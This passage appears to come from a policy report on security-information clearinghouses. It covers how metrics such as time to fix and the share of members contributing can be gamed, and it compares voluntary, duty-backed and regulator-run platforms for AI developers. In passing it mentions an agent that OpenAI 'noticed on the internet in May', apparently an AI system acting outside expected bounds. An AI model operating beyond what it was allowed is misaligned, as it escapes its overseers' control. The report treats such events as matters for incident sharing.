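Some figures would be easy to publish. CISA's *VDP Platform Fact Sheet* (2024) describes a system through which federal agencies receive flaw reports. It automatically counts the valid reports and those still open, and gives the median age of the open ones. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that many of the measures in CISA's September plan for the CVE program could already be calculated, but nobody had published them. She also wanted CISA to explain why it chose those measures, in case they were just the easiest to collect.

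**Time from report to fix** is the most useful measure for a clearinghouse, but the simplest way to game it is to fix only the easy flaws. If a platform has 20 reports, fixes ten in three days each and leaves the other ten open for 200 days, its average time to fix is three days. Also publishing the median age of open reports, which is 200 days in this example, would expose the problem.

The platform could also measure the time until a patch is published, but a hospital that uses the software is no safer until it installs the patch. According to the Linux Foundation, JPMorganChase's security chief wants Akrites to count installed patches. That is a better measure, but only the hospital knows whether it has installed the patch.

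Rewarding speed can also encourage rushed patches, which unnamed sources blamed for most of November's outages. According to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026), the director of national intelligence attributed the outages more generally to maintenance and technical changes, and newly installed routers caused one grounding of flights. Even so, a platform that publishes its patching speed should also publish how many of its patches failed.

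The share of members contributing shows whether members share information or only receive it. A member can game this measure by sending something trivial once a year. The host can game it by removing members who don't contribute, since 20 contributors are 20 percent of 100 members but 50 percent of 40. Counting the members whose information somebody else used would be better, although it would be unfair to a small utility that never finds anything new.

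The share of warnings that recipients acted on comes closest to measuring operational work. But recipients can report action they didn't take, and the host can improve its score by sending warnings about updates that most members have already installed. An outside auditor could choose ten warnings at random, ask the recipients what they changed and when, and publish only the totals. This would work for a confidential body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which could then support its claims without revealing which members were affected.

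Judging any of these figures requires a baseline, which Moussouris recommends taking before a program starts. A host could choose an unusually bad month as its baseline, so it should publish the figures before opening. AI has also been increasing the number of reports so fast that patching times could get worse even if a clearinghouse were helping. Comparing the clearinghouse's cases with similar flaws reported elsewhere would partly correct for this, provided it did not choose the easiest cases.

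Gold Eagle has published no baseline, but outsiders could assemble a rough one. By Moussouris's count, maintainers had patched 97 of nearly 1,600 valid flaws from Anthropic's program, or about 6 percent, when Gold Eagle opened. Some of those reports were recent, so a fair comparison would use flaws of the same age.

### Voluntary, with a duty beside it, or run by the regulator

| | Purely voluntary | Voluntary, with a separate reporting duty | Run by the regulator |
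|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Companies that see a benefit | The same companies, while the duty also reaches the unwilling | Companies the regulator supervises or can persuade |
| What it carries best | Jailbreaks, attackers' methods, software flaws | Near misses by choice, serious incidents by law | Instructions and common standards |
| Most likely failure | Silence about embarrassing events | Lawyers slow down the voluntary messages | Companies say as little as they can |
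| Close example | Frontier Model Forum | NASA's reporting system beside the FAA | Japan's working group |

Purely voluntary platforms are quick to set up and can allow candid discussion, but companies decide what to leave out. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies might hesitate to tell the government about a flaw that has no fix yet, because it is unclear what protection they would get. He wants stronger legal protection for companies that report, and thinks encouraging them sometimes takes "the carrot and the stick". CISA can already shield voluntary incident reports from public disclosure, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, but a regulator can still act on what it learns elsewhere.

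For AI developers, a voluntary platform with a separate reporting duty looks like the best of the three. The duty would cover cases like Google's, and developers could use the platform to share unusual events that fall below any legal threshold, such as the agent that OpenAI noticed on the internet in May. The main drawback is extra work in the first hours of an incident, when the same engineers may have to contain the damage, warn other developers and fill in a regulator's form. Different deadlines would help, because a developer could send its competitors a rough warning on the first day and the regulator a careful report within five days, as long as the law prevented a mistaken early warning from being held against it.

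A regulator is a better host when members already answer to it and mainly need instructions. Japanese banks were used to their regulator's guidance, so the working group could use that relationship to distribute its advice within days. Frontier developers work in many countries and have no common supervisor, so a platform run by one government's regulator would leave other governments dependent on what that government chose to pass on.
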